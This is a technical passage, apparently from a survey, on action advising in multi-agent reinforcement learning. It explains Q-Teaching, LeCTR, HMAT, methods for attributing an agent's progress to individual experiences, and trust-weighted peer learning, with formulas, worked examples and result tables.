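Fachantidis and colleagues also proposed Q-Teaching, in which the teacher learns when to advise. At each step of the student's training, the teacher either suggests its best action, a*, or stays silent. It learns this choice by Q-learning, with a second value function and a reward of its own. Silence earns 0, and advice earns

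r_T = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, â)

The Q-values are the teacher's estimates for the task, and â is the action the student has announced. If the student does not announce its actions, â is the action with the lowest Q-value, so the reward equals state importance. The teacher then needs no threshold, because it learns where to use its advice budget to maximize the total importance of the states in which it advises.

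Q-Teaching did about as well as the importance rule with a hand-tuned threshold when the teacher was an expert and the students did not announce their actions. Students with the simpler view of the game averaged 2,048 points over training with Q-Teaching, 2,027 with the importance rule and 1,485 without advice. Students with the richer view averaged 3,116 with Q-Teaching, 3,162 with the importance rule and 3,080 without advice. The differences between Q-Teaching and the importance rule were not statistically significant.

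In Q-Teaching, the teacher still recommends its own best action, and its reward still reflects its own estimate of how good the advice was, whether or not the student learned from it.

### Learning the task and learning to advise

LeCTR (Learning to Coordinate and Teach Reinforcement), which Omidshafiei and colleagues presented in its final form in 2019, changes both. It gives a team two learning problems. In the task problem, agents learn to earn as much reward as possible. In the advising problem, they learn to speed up one another's progress on the task. Each agent has one policy for the task and two for advising: a student policy for deciding when to ask for advice, and a teacher policy for deciding whether to answer and what to suggest.

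An exchange in which A is the student and B the teacher goes as follows:

1. A's task policy picks an action.
2. A's student policy receives A's observation and A's Q-values for every action in that state. It decides whether to ask for advice.
3. If A asks, B's teacher policy receives the same observation and Q-values, along with B's own Q-values for A's situation. It suggests one of A's actions or declines to advise.
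4. A takes the suggested action, or its original one if B declines.
5. A updates its Q-values from the result, as it would after any other step.

B can ask A for advice about its own state at the same time. Neither agent sends its network or its full table of values, which might be private or too large to transmit.

Suppose that in the hallway task, A is in cell 12 and its Q-values for left and right are both 0. B's values for that cell are 0.3 for left and 0.6 for right, because B has been earning its rewards at the right-hand end. If B used AdHocTD, the method based on visit counts and importance, it would recommend "right" if it answered. B's teacher policy receives the cell number and the four Q-values, and can learn that "left" is more useful to A, since the pair earns nothing if both agents go right.

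### Two alternating phases and a central critic

LeCTR trains the advising policies over many rounds, each with two phases. In the first phase, the agents start with blank task policies and learn the task while advising one another with their current student and teacher policies. This phase lasts 50 learning iterations in the repeated game, 100 in the hallway and 150 in a larger grid called Room. After each exchange of advice, the agents compute a reward meant to reflect the student's progress and store it with a record of the exchange. In the second phase, LeCTR uses these records to improve the student and teacher policies. The agents then discard their task policies and start the task again with the improved advising policies.

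During the first phase, each agent updates its task policy using only its latest step, so any change in the student's estimates right after a piece of advice must come from that advice. This no longer holds when a deep network trains on random batches from a replay buffer.

The asking agent's student policy and the answering agent's teacher policy receive the same reward, because the advice depends on both. Neither receives a reward if no advice is exchanged. To encourage cooperation, LeCTR trains all four advising policies on the sum of the rewards from both directions of teaching.

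Because the four policies change together, it is hard to tell which of them deserves credit for a good result. LeCTR handles this with a central critic, a neural network that receives the observations and decisions of all four policies and estimates the total discounted progress reward that will follow. It learns by reducing the squared error

(r̃ + γ̃ · Q̃(õ′, ã′) − Q̃(õ, ã))²

This has the same structure as the error in Q-learning. The tildes mark quantities in the advising problem: r̃ is the summed progress reward, õ and ã are the four policies' observations and decisions, õ′ and ã′ are those at the next step, and γ̃ is the discount factor. Each policy shifts toward decisions that the critic rates more highly. γ̃ is 0.99, compared with 0.95 in the task, because the benefits of advice can take a long time to appear. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight at 0.99 but less than 1%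 at 0.95. The critic is necessary only during training. Afterward, each policy uses its own inputs.

### Why not reward teachers for task success?

The simplest reward for a teacher is the task reward the student earns by following its advice. Omidshafiei and colleagues tried this in the repeated game. While the teachers were present, the pair's return rose steadily as the teachers trained. But new students who learned with the trained teachers did poorly when they then played on their own.

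The teachers had learned to dictate good actions at every step, which earned them the task reward whether or not the students' own policies improved. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that these teachers never suggested exploratory actions. This could, for example, harm a student whose initial estimates are too high. If a student in a one-round version of the game starts with an estimate of 2 for both actions and always follows advice to pick action 1, its estimate for that action falls toward the true payoff of 1. Its estimate for action 2, which it has never tried, stays at 2, so it picks action 2 once the teacher leaves.

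### Six measures of progress

Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore compared six rewards meant to reflect the student's learning. Three of them use the temporal-difference (TD) error δ, the gap between the new evidence from a step and the student's old estimate:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

To see how the measures differ, suppose a student in cell 15 of the hallway values "left" at 0.3 and "right" at 0.2, so it intends to go left. Its teacher values them at 0.6 and 0.8 and advises it to go right. As in the earlier Q-learning example, the new evidence is 0.72 and the student's estimate for "right" rises to 0.46, so its error falls from 0.52 to 0.26. In the table, θ is what the student has learned before the update, and θ′ is what it has learned after. In the first row, they refer to what the pair has learned.

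| Measure | Formula | Reward in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value gain: how much better the pair now performs | V(θ′) − V(θ) | 0.03, if the pair's expected return rises from 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Q-teaching reward: the teacher's best action against the student's intended one | max Q_T(s, a) − Q_T(s, intended action) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Loss gain: the fall in the student's squared error | L(θ) − L(θ′), where L = δ² | 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20 |
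| Loss-gradient gain: the squared size of the gradient that drives the update | ‖∇L(θ)‖² | (2 × 0.52)² = 1.08 |
| TD gain: the fall in the size of the TD error | \|δ\| − \|δ′\| | 0.52 − 0.26 = 0.26 |
| Value estimation gain: whether the student's best estimate exceeds a threshold τ | 1 if max Q(s, a) > τ, otherwise 0 | 1, if τ = 0.4 |

Joint value gain is the most direct measure, but it requires the agents to play test games after every piece of advice. It is also noisy, because the value of a policy can depend heavily on how the agents started. The Q-teaching reward, adapted from Q-Teaching, takes little compute but does not depend on whether the student learned anything.

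Loss gain, loss-gradient gain and TD gain share a weakness. If the student keeps its values in a table and its estimates for the next state don't change, all three depend only on the size of the TD error before the update. They therefore reward the teacher for surprising the student, and the reward is the same whether a result is 0.5 better or 0.5 worse than expected. The TD error also depends on the student's own estimate for the next state, which may be wrong.

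Value estimation gain gives the teacher a reward of 1 whenever the student's highest value estimate is above a threshold τ. The estimate may already have been above τ before the advice, so the measure doesn't capture a gain, despite its name. It is used because a student's estimates rise as it learns to reach rewards. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest setting τ to a fraction of the value that agents estimate when they learn without teaching.

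### What the advisers achieved

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested the measures in the repeated game, the hallway and Room. Room is a 17-by-5 grid that works like the hallway, except that agents can also move up and down. The learners used Q-learning, with tables in the repeated game and tile coding, a simple form of approximation, in the other two tasks. Each condition had 50 independent trials. The table shows the AUC from tests in which the learners acted without advice.

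| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 272 | 36 | 22 |
| Early advising, expert teachers | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Importance rule, expert teachers | 45 | 39 | 48 |
| Mistake correcting, expert teachers | 45 | 39 | 51 |
| AdHocVisit | 244 | 38 | 22 |
| AdHocTD | 184 | 26 | 26 |
| LeCTR, joint value gain | 405 | 21 | 6 |
| LeCTR, Q-teaching reward | 443 | 12 | 11 |
| LeCTR, TD gain | 340 | 15 | 25 |
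| LeCTR, loss gain | 375 | 13 | 30 |
| LeCTR, loss-gradient gain | 430 | 27 | 56 |
| LeCTR, value estimation gain | 443 | 71 | 79 |

With value estimation gain, LeCTR roughly doubled the AUC in Hallway compared with no teaching, from 36 to 71, and more than tripled it in Room, from 22 to 79. It also made learning more reliable, raising the average final score in Hallway from 0.56 to 0.77 and reducing the standard deviation across pairs from 0.35 to a value that rounds to zero. The advice stopped improving after about four to six training epochs.

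The choice of measure mattered. In the repeated game, all six versions of LeCTR beat learning alone. In Hallway, every version except value estimation gain did worse than no teaching, and in Room two of those five did. Training an adviser on a plausible measure of progress can therefore be worse than having no adviser. Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute the poor results of loss gain and TD gain to noise in the students' errors. They suspect that value estimation gain worked best because its reward of 0 or 1 filters out much of that noise.

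The older methods did poorly partly because the tasks require teammates to do opposite things. In Hallway and Room, the importance rule and mistake correcting led agents to the more distant goals, which still earned the reward because the grids are symmetrical. With early advising, agents advised each other so much that they rarely or never reached both goals together. Such tasks suit a method that learns what to advise. Its advantage might be smaller where teammates need similar skills, as in the robot-soccer task on which da Silva, Glatt and Costa tested AdHocTD.

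### Different actions, costly messages and new rooms

In one test of whether the learned advice could adapt, Omidshafiei and colleagues rotated one agent's action set in Room. After a 90-degree rotation, the first action on the list meant "up" to one agent and "left" to the other. The importance rule and mistake correcting fell to an AUC of 0 at every rotation, because their teachers kept sending the number of their own best action. AdHocVisit did reasonably well because it left students some room to explore. LeCTR had the highest AUC at every rotation. Its teacher policy chooses from the student's list of actions and learns from the results what each one is good for, so an action doesn't have to mean the same thing to both agents.

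In another test, LeCTR subtracted a penalty for each advice message from the progress reward. In Hallway, when there was no penalty, both agents advised, each recommending a different direction and sometimes suggesting exploratory moves. When the penalty was 0.5 per message, one agent did most of the advising and recommended moves opposite to its own, while the other mostly stayed silent. At that rate, the penalties for two messages total 1, which cancels out the reward if only one of the two students is above the threshold.

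A penalty for advising may be useful even when communication is free. Value estimation gain keeps rewarding a teacher for advising a student whose value estimates are already high, but gives no reward for declining to advise. With this reward alone, a teacher has little reason to stop advising once the student has learned the task.

In their last test, Omidshafiei and colleagues tried advisers on new tasks. They first trained the advisers to help agents use what they had learned in one version of Room when the starting positions were swapped. They then fixed these advising policies and used them in mirror images of the room. Pairs with the fixed advisers reached an AUC of 68, compared with 24 for pairs that learned without advice. This shows that an adviser can be useful beyond the exact task it trained on. But the advised pairs could also draw on task policies from a related room, which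 the others lacked, so the result doesn't separate the value of that knowledge from the value of the learned advising. Mirror images of one grid are also only mildly new, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

### How far the results carry

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared six measures on three small tasks, then used the best one in the final version of LeCTR and reported results on the same tasks. Its lead in Hallway is too large to be explained by chance in picking the best of six, but the comparison doesn't show that it would do best on other tasks. Kim, Liu and colleagues later found that another measure did better in box-pushing tasks (*Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents*, 2019).

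Like the importance rule, the winning measure needs a threshold. If the threshold is too low, almost any advice earns the reward, and if it is too high, none does until late in training. It can be set as a fraction of the value reached without teaching, but that requires a separate training run first, and someone still has to choose the fraction. The measure also relies on the student's own estimates, so it can't distinguish a student that has learned a lot from one whose estimates are too high.

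All of LeCTR's original tests used two agents. In larger teams, a student may receive several suggestions at once. Omidshafiei and colleagues left that problem to future work and suggested a majority vote as one option. Liang and Li (2020), in *Parallel Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared their own method with LeCTR using majority voting. In teams of four, LeCTR earned more reward than AdHocTD in two treasure-collecting tasks (29.9 against 18.8 and 20.8 against 8.2). In a third task, where agents had to cover a set of landmarks, the two methods earned about equal reward, but LeCTR's teams succeeded more often (81% of the time against 69%).

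With twelve agents, LeCTR lost most of this lead. It earned 11.7 to AdHocTD's 12.6 in the first treasure task and −2.8 to AdHocTD's −3.3 in the second. In the landmark game, LeCTR succeeded 41% of the time and AdHocTD 43%. Liang and Li suspect that the cause was the central critic, which had limited time to train. With two agents, the critic receives the observations of two student policies and two teacher policies. If each of twelve agents could advise every other, the critic would receive 12 student observations and 132 teacher observations.

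LeCTR's advisers may also no longer be peers by the end of training. In the final comparison, their task policies start from scratch, but their teacher policies have already trained on many rounds of the same task. A teacher policy could in principle have memorized the solution to Hallway, "send this teammate left", and give it to each new student as advice. The results show that advisers with this prior training speed up learning, but not that two agents meeting a task for the first time could train useful advisers while they learn it.

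### When is the training repaid?

The AUC of 71 in Hallway covers only the students' own learning, not the earlier rounds that trained their advisers. Kim and colleagues, who extended LeCTR to deep networks, call one complete run of task learning a session. A teacher policy needs many sessions to learn to advise, just as a task policy needs many episodes to learn a task. If the task policies take 500 episodes to settle, the teacher has to plan over a period 500 times as long as a task policy does. Running sessions in parallel reduced the waiting time roughly in proportion to the number of processor threads, but the teachers still need the same amount of experience.

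The number of later learners needed to repay this cost is

(sessions × episodes per session) ÷ episodes saved per later learner

For example, if training a pair of advisers takes 500 sessions of 100 episodes, and the advisers then save each new pair of learners 50 episodes, they must teach 1,000 new pairs to save as many episodes as their training used.

Fachantidis and colleagues trained a Q-Teaching teacher for 500 sessions. A session could end as soon as the teacher had used up its advice budget, so sessions averaged only 18 to 42 student episodes. The total was between 9,000 and 21,000 episodes, compared with 1,000 to train one student. An earlier method by Zimmer and colleagues had to observe all 1,000 episodes of each student's training, which adds up to 500,000 over 500 sessions.

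Tuning a hand-written rule also takes many episodes. Even with a single run of 1,000 episodes per threshold, Torrey and Taylor's search over ten thresholds would take 10,000 episodes for each pairing. If those episodes are counted, Q-Teaching does not need many more than the importance rule, and it avoids the search for a threshold. LeCTR with value estimation gain needs many sessions to train its advisers, and its reward also has a threshold to tune.

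A pair of agents that only has to solve Hallway once would gain nothing from training advisers, since every round of that training already produces task policies for Hallway that the pair could keep. Training advisers makes sense if new learners keep arriving and can't simply copy a finished policy. Omidshafiei and colleagues give the examples of robots from different companies that can't share their full policies, and of long-running systems in which agents must repeatedly learn to work with new teammates. It could also make sense if the advisers can train in simulation and the later learners practice on real machines, where each episode is expensive. In all these cases, the advice has to work for students and tasks that differ somewhat from those in training, so the mirrored-room test matters more to the case for LeCTR than its small scale suggests.

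Since then, researchers on action advising have mostly chosen methods that need less computation. In *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning*, Campbell, Guo and colleagues (2023) wrote that training teachers by reinforcement learning takes so much computation that the field turned to simpler approaches, such as storing past advice for reuse. Castagna's 2025 thesis sorts advising strategies into twelve types, including importance, visit counts and confidence, and none is a teacher policy trained on a student's progress.

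The idea has returned in work on language models, where one trained teacher can serve many students. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) argues that rewarding a model for solving problems does not train it to write explanations that other models can learn from. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a tutor model on how much its student improves, and tests the student without the tutoring transcript to measure its unaided ability. Neither paper studies peers that learn a task together.

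## Why is advice harder to evaluate when the student is a deep network?

LeCTR could trace a student's progress to a single piece of advice because its students used tables or tile coding and updated from one step at a time. Deep networks usually learn from many past experiences at once, which makes it hard to tell what one piece of advice contributed.

### One advised step in a batch of fifty

When a student that stores its values in a table follows advice to go right from cell 15 of the hallway, the update changes one table entry. Tile coding describes a state by the cell it falls into on each of several overlapping grids, so an update also affects neighboring states, but the whole change comes from one experience.

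A deep network shares its weights across all states, so learning about one state also shifts its estimates for others. Consecutive steps tend to be similar, and a network that trains only on the latest one can forget what it learned about other states. The agent therefore stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of them to keep learning stable.

Suppose a student draws a batch of 50 experiences, of which one followed the latest advice and the other 49 came from earlier advice or the student's own choices. After the update, the student's average test score rises from 0.50 to 0.53. The other 49 may have raised the score by 0.04 while the latest advice lowered it by 0.01, but a teacher rewarded for the overall change would still receive a reward of 0.03 and learn to repeat bad advice.

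The batch may not include the latest experience. A random batch of 50 from a buffer of 10,000 experiences has a 0.5% chance of including any particular one. The student may first learn from the advised step long after the teacher has received its reward.

Kim and colleagues call this the teacher credit-assignment problem. When they tried to solve it by making deep students learn only from their latest experience, as a table learner does, the teachers had a good estimate of what their advice did, but the students' networks were too unstable to learn the task. They tested this with LeCTR in two box-pushing tasks, where students without a teacher reached an AUC of 148 and 1,833. With LeCTR and random batches, the AUC was 81 and 1,739, a drop they attribute to wrongly assigned credit. With LeCTR and updates from the latest experience only, it was 17 and 272.

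The length of a session, one complete run of task learning, adds to the difficulty. If a session takes 500 episodes of T steps, the teacher has to plan over 500T steps, or 25,000 when T is 50. Advice in the first few episodes can affect everything the student does afterward, and thousands of other decisions affect the same learning curve.

### A copy that learns only from the advice

Kim and colleagues' solution, published in 2020, is hierarchical multiagent teaching (HMAT). It adapts a method that Xu and colleagues had developed in 2018 to teach a single agent how to explore. HMAT repeats three phases throughout a session:

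1. The two agents advise each other for a whole episode and record the resulting experiences.
2. HMAT makes temporary copies of both agents' task policies and updates the copies for a few iterations, using only the experiences from that episode. The copies then practice the task together without advice. The total reward they earn becomes the reward for the teacher policies.
3. The real agents update their task policies from random batches in their replay buffers, which now include the advised and practice experiences. The teacher policies update at regular intervals from a buffer of their own.

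The real agents can therefore learn from mixed batches, while the copies show the effect of the latest advice. Older experiences affect the copies' starting point but are not used in their update. Training on a whole episode also gives the copies enough data for a stable update, which a single advised step would not.

The method assigns credit to each episode of advice as a whole, so if a teacher gives nine useful suggestions and one harmful one, all ten receive the same reward. The teacher can learn to avoid the harmful suggestion only by comparing many episodes with and without it. Because the two copies practice as a pair, the reward also doesn't show which teacher helped more.

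In the simpler of the two tasks, an episode lasts 50 steps and each of the copies' practice runs lasts 100, so two of every three episodes in a session are practice. Kim and colleagues count these episodes in HMAT's learning curves, which makes its comparison with other methods fairer. The real agents also learn from the practice.

The reward depends on how well the copies perform, not on how much they have improved, so advice to a competent student can earn more than advice that helps a beginner improve quickly. HMAT therefore gives the teacher policies the average rewards from recent episodes and the time left in the session, so that they can learn what score to expect at each stage.

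Kim and colleagues also tried rewarding teachers for the difference between practice scores before and after advising. This reward measures improvement more directly but did worse, with an AUC of 417 against 458 in the simpler task and 4,758 against 5,032 in the harder one. Noise may be part of the reason. If two independent practice scores each have a standard deviation of 2, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.8.

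To check the practice score, Kim and colleagues trained expert policies and measured how far the students' actions were from the experts'. The two measures had a correlation of 0.946. But both describe a student's skill at a given point and should improve as it trains. The high correlation shows that the practice score tracks skill, but it is weaker evidence that the score can separate good advice from bad within one stage of training.

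### Advising places instead of moves

HMAT also changes what the teacher suggests. It divides each agent's task policy into a manager and a worker. Every five steps, the manager chooses a sub-goal, which here is a point on a plane. The worker chooses the forces that move the agent toward that point, and receives a higher training reward the closer the agent gets. The manager learns from the reward for the task itself.

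The teacher advises only the student's manager. Suppose a box sits at (−0.25, 0) and the agents have to push it left. The teacher could suggest that the student go to (0, 0), on the box's right side, and the student's worker would handle the movement. In a 50-step episode, the teacher makes at most 10 suggestions instead of 50. This shortens the sequence of decisions it has to learn from, and each suggestion has a larger effect on what the student experiences.

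Before the student acts on its own sub-goal, the teacher policy receives that sub-goal, both agents' observations, and the sub-goal the teacher would choose in the student's place. It also receives both agents' value estimates for these options. It then decides whether to give advice and, if so, which sub-goal to suggest. Unlike in LeCTR, the student does not decide when to ask, and it always follows the advice.

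### What teaching added in the box-pushing tasks

In the one-box task, two agents have to push a round box to a target on the left. The box moves only when both push it, so neither can discover the reward alone. The two-box task adds a second box, three times as heavy, which the agents have to push to the right. Its episodes last 100 steps. A session has 600 episodes in the one-box task and 1,800 in the two-box task.

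The table shows the average AUC over ten sessions. Each agent has a single network that chooses forces directly in the "moves" columns, and a manager and a worker in the "sub-goals" columns. The hand-written rule is a version of Amir and colleagues' jointly initiated advice. In this version, both agents use state importance, and the teacher advises only if it disagrees with the student's choice.

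| Method | One box, moves | One box, sub-goals | Two boxes, moves | Two boxes, sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 148 | 427 | 1,833 | 4,288 |
| LeCTR, random batches | 81 | 265 | 1,739 | 2,820 |
| LeCTR, latest experience only | 17 | 70 | 272 | 306 |
| Hand-written rule | 200 | 433 | 2,742 | 4,691 |
| HMAT's teaching method | 274 | 458 | 2,608 | 5,032 |

The full version of HMAT did best in both tasks, but the hierarchy accounted for about 90% of its lead over the simplest learners in the one-box task and about three quarters in the two-box task. In the one-box task, switching from moves to sub-goals raised the AUC from 148 to 427 without any teaching, and teaching then raised it another 7%, to 458. In the two-box task, sub-goals raised the AUC from 1,833 to 4,288, and teaching raised it another 17%, to 5,032.

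Even the gain from sub-goals comes partly from earlier training. Kim and colleagues pretrained the workers to reach random points and then froze their policies, so agents with sub-goals started each session already able to move where their managers sent them. Agents without sub-goals had to learn to move and push at the same time.

Teaching produced larger relative gains for agents without the hierarchy, raising their AUC by 85% in the one-box task and 42% in the two-box task. In the two-box task, the hand-written rule did slightly better than HMAT's method for these agents, but the difference is small compared with the variation between sessions.

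The hand-written rule is a tougher comparison for HMAT than no teaching, because it doesn't need many sessions to train a teacher. Among agents with sub-goals, the rule produced about a fifth of HMAT's gain from teaching in the one-box task and just over half in the two-box task. HMAT's trained teachers still had a significant lead in both.

Teaching improved learning speed more clearly than final skill in the one-box task. The average final reward was −10.10 with HMAT and −10.24 without teaching, a difference well within the variation between sessions. In the two-box task, HMAT raised the average final reward from −31.55 to −27.49 and reduced the standard deviation across sessions from 3.51 to 0.96.

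With sub-goals, LeCTR scored 265 in the one-box task and 2,820 in the two-box task, far below the same learners without a teacher. A version of HMAT that used value estimation gain, the measure that had worked best in LeCTR's original tests, helps show the effect of HMAT's copies. It scored 424 in the one-box task, about the same as no teaching, and 4,694 in the two-box task. Training copies on a whole episode of advice was thus enough to prevent the harm, but in the one-box task teaching helped only when the reward was the practice score.

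### New students, new tasks and agents with prior training

Kim and colleagues then tested whether a trained teacher could help students it had not met. They created seven students, each of which could push the box to a different area. They used five to train the teacher, one for validation and one for the test. With its teaching policy fixed, the teacher helped the test student reach an AUC of 400, compared with 369 without teaching. In another test, a teacher that had learned to help a beginner push the box to the left gave advice on pushing it to the right. The AUC was 414 with teaching and 363 without.

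These gains of 8% and 14% come from one new student and one new direction, in a task where the physics and the need for two agents stayed the same. The comparison also leaves out the teacher's training sessions.

The researchers also changed the student's action space, for example by rotating it 180 degrees, so that the teacher's instruction to go left would send the student right. The hand-written rule did worse, while HMAT had the highest AUC at every rotation. LeCTR had shown a similar result in a small grid, and this extends it to deep networks and continuous movement.

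In each of these experiments, at least one agent had already been trained. In the one-box task, one agent had learned to push the box with another partner, and its new teammate knew nothing about the task, which is close to the older setup of an expert and a beginner. The two-box task is more like peer teaching, because one agent had practiced with the light box and the other with the heavy one, so each had something to teach. But Kim and colleagues had deliberately trained them on different boxes. The results show that agents can exchange skills they already have, but not whether HMAT would help two agents that develop their skills while they teach. Every experiment used only two agents, and the researchers left larger teams to future work.

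### Measuring the effect of a single experience

Later research has made progress on a closely related problem, measuring how an experience affects a single deep learner. The most direct method, leave-one-out, is to retrain the agent without the experience and compare the results. This shows what the student would have lacked without the advice, whereas HMAT's copies show what the student can do after learning from it. If the student would soon have found the same move by itself, the advice could still improve the copy's score but make little difference to the final policy.

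Leave-one-out usually takes too much computation. An agent that makes 1,000 updates and collects 1,000 experiences would need a million updates to test them all. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated that leave-one-out would take about 462 days for one simulated walking robot. Their alternative, which took about one day, assigns each experience a random half of the network and trains only that half on it. The other half provides an estimate of what the agent would be like without that experience.

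In four simulated robot tasks, this method correctly identified the direction of an experience's effect on the agent's value estimate for that same experience over 90% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since training on an experience should improve the estimate for it. Evaluating advice is harder because it requires knowing how the experience affects later performance elsewhere.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to score each experience's contribution to an update. Each experience pushes the network's weights in some direction, called its gradient. Its score is the dot product of this gradient and the direction that would improve the agent's expected reward. If that direction is (0.2, 0.4), an experience that pushes the weights by (0.3, 0.1) scores 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, while one that pushes them by (0.1, −0.2) scores 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. In the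 batch of 50, the advised step could have a negative score even though the student improved overall.

Hu and colleagues removed experiences with negative scores, which reduced the number of training rounds needed to match ordinary learning by 20% to 67%, depending on the task. The most harmful experiences tended to be those for which the agent had misjudged how good an action was. But the scores cover only one round of training, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't be clearly interpreted as showing what would have happened without an experience.

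Whether an experience seems helpful or harmful can depend on how long its effects are tracked. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, followed the effects of individual experiences over several rounds in a simulated moon landing. Some experiences that helped stabilize the lander appeared harmful at first but proved useful later. Across six tasks, filtering experiences by their estimated longer-term effect let agents match ordinary training with an average of 42.8% less new experience.

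The estimates were still rough. In two simulated robot tasks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of experiences was 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignored later updates. Such estimates can help decide, for example, which tenth of a large dataset to discard, but they are weak evidence about whether a single suggestion was good.

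An experience also affects which data the agent collects next. Suppose B's advice brings A to the far end of the hallway for the first time, and A returns in later episodes and learns the route. If a researcher deletes the advised step but keeps the later episodes, A still learns the route, so the advice appears to have had little effect. If the researcher instead reruns the later episodes without letting A learn from that step, A may never go back, and the advice appears decisive.

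*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) gives an example in which these two calculations have opposite signs. It also proves that, in general, replaying recorded data cannot reveal the effect an experience has when the learner is free to collect new data. Liu and colleagues found that including this effect barely changed their estimates, but they measured it over only two consecutive rounds and expect that it could matter more in other settings. It may matter more in advising, since advice is often meant to lead a student to states it would not otherwise have reached.

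HMAT's idea of testing a copy has also reappeared in language-model training. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes SOAR, a 2026 method by Sundaram and colleagues in which one model writes practice problems for another. SOAR trains a copy of the student on a group of problems and rewards the problem writer according to how much the copy improves on a separate set. *GASP* (2026) notes that this reward can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard.

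SOAR also uses a lot of compute. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, each step required 16 training runs, and the 256 candidate problems shared only two to four different reward values. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours. *CompassPlay* replaces these runs with a comparison of gradients, similar to Hu and colleagues' method, and so gives each problem its own score. It completed 200 steps in 95 GPU-hours on average and achieved higher accuracy than SOAR, although SOAR was run only once.

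The less demanding method needs a reliable example of what the student should learn. For coding, *CompassPlay* used 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. Peers that all start untrained have no such reference, and their own estimates may be misleading. HMAT doesn't need one because it scores its copies on the task itself, but this requires extra episodes.

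## What should a student do with the advice it receives?

In most of the methods described so far, the student takes the advised action once and then discards the advice. Students in HMAT always follow the advice they receive, as do students in AdHocTD, who use a vote to choose the action if several teammates reply. This makes sense when the teacher is an expert, but a student among peers has to decide whose advice to follow, when to refuse it, and whether to keep it for later.

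### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote among advisers helps if they are usually right and make different mistakes. If three advisers choose between two actions and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, like each adviser alone. If each is right only 40% of the time, again independently, the majority is right 35% of the time.

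Peers tend to share mistakes because they all find the easy rewards first. Ba, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a gold-mining task with this problem. An agent can pick up stones worth 0.3 each, one per step, or stand at a gold mine for ten steps, losing 1 point per step, and then receive 30. Ten steps of mining earn 20 points, compared with 3 for collecting stones. But an agent that leaves the mine after five steps has lost 5 points and gained nothing, so beginners learn to prefer stones. With AdHocTD, the more experienced agents passed this preference on to the whole team. A majority vote would not have helped, because most of the agents voting preferred stones.

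Experts can also share an error if the task changes after their training. In *The Consensus Paradox* (Mesto and Cruz, 2026), four expert teachers guided a learner through a grid where the goal kept moving. The learner succeeded 32.3% of the time when it used a vote weighted by the teachers' confidence, and 34.5% of the time when it picked a teacher at random. The difference is small, but the vote should have been clearly better if combining experts were enough. Mesto and Cruz attribute the result to experts whose knowledge was out of date but who still had a lot of weight in the vote.

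### Learning whom to trust

A student can track how well each adviser's suggestions turn out instead of counting votes. Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2024), in *Peer Learning*, treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to try them all to find the best one, but every try on a poor machine costs money. The quality of peers' advice also changes as they learn, so recent results should count for more than old ones.

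In their method, a group of untrained agents practices the same task, each in its own copy of the environment. At every step, each agent sends its state to all the others, in effect asking, "What would you do in my situation?" It then chooses between their suggestions and its own. Agent i follows agent j with probability

P(follow j) = exp(v_j / τ) ÷ Σ exp(v_k / τ)

where v_j is the weight that i gives to j, and the sum runs over all the agents, including i. The temperature τ controls how much the agent experiments, and it can fall during training. For example, a student might give weights of 0.22 to B, −0.05 to C and 0 to itself. At a temperature of 1, it follows B 39% of the time, itself 31% and C 30%. At 0.1, it follows B 85% of the time.

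Derstroff and colleagues proposed three ways to set the weights:

- The critic uses the student's own Q-value for the suggested action, v_j = Q_i(s, a_j). This judges the suggestion and ignores who made it. Early in training, the student's Q-values may be so poor that it rejects good advice.
- Trust values rate the adviser by the results of its past advice: v_j ← (1 − α) · v_j + α · (r + γ · Q_i(s′, a′)), where a′ is the action the student's own policy would take next.
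- Agent values use the same update, but the whole group shares one rating for each adviser, so a student can learn from its teammates' experience of an adviser.

For the last two, the student can also subtract Q_i(s, π_i(s)), the value it expected its own choice to have. If B's advice brings no reward but leads to a state worth 0.8, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student expected 0.5 from its own action, B's advice gained it 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. Without this subtraction, an adviser would get credit for advice in states where any action would have worked well.

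The experiments set α to 0.99, which means that under the rule as written, the latest evidence makes up 99% of the new rating. This lets ratings keep up with a peer that improves quickly, but one lucky suggestion can outweigh a long record.

The tasks were to control four simulated walking robots with continuous movements and to navigate a grid called Room, where the agent starts in the center and must reach a random position on the border. The walking robots learned in groups of four. The table shows the average reward over training for the version that combines all three weights and subtracts the student's own expected value.

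| Task | Learning alone | Early advising | Random choice of adviser | Learned choice of adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,270 | 7,553 | 9,129 | 9,014 |
| Walker2d | 1,558 | 248 | 1,970 | 2,160 |
| Ant | 2,694 | −2,222 | 2,109 | 2,459 |
| Hopper | 2,059 | 549 | 2,483 | 2,123 |
| Room, 21 × 21 | 46 | 12 | 68 | 72 |
| Room, 27 × 27 | 32 | 8 | 69 | 58 |

Peer learning clearly helped in Room and Walker2d. In HalfCheetah and Ant, agents that learned alone had slightly higher averages, though the differences were well within the variation between runs. LeCTR, which trains its advisers, scored only 15 and 5 in the two Room grids.

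The random choice did surprisingly well, beating the learned choice in three of the six tasks. In a separate comparison that combined the four walking tasks on a scale from 0 to 100, agents scored 59.7 alone, 65.0 with randomly chosen advisers and 67.1 with the learned choice. So about 70% of the improvement came from following other agents at all, rather than from learning which ones to follow.

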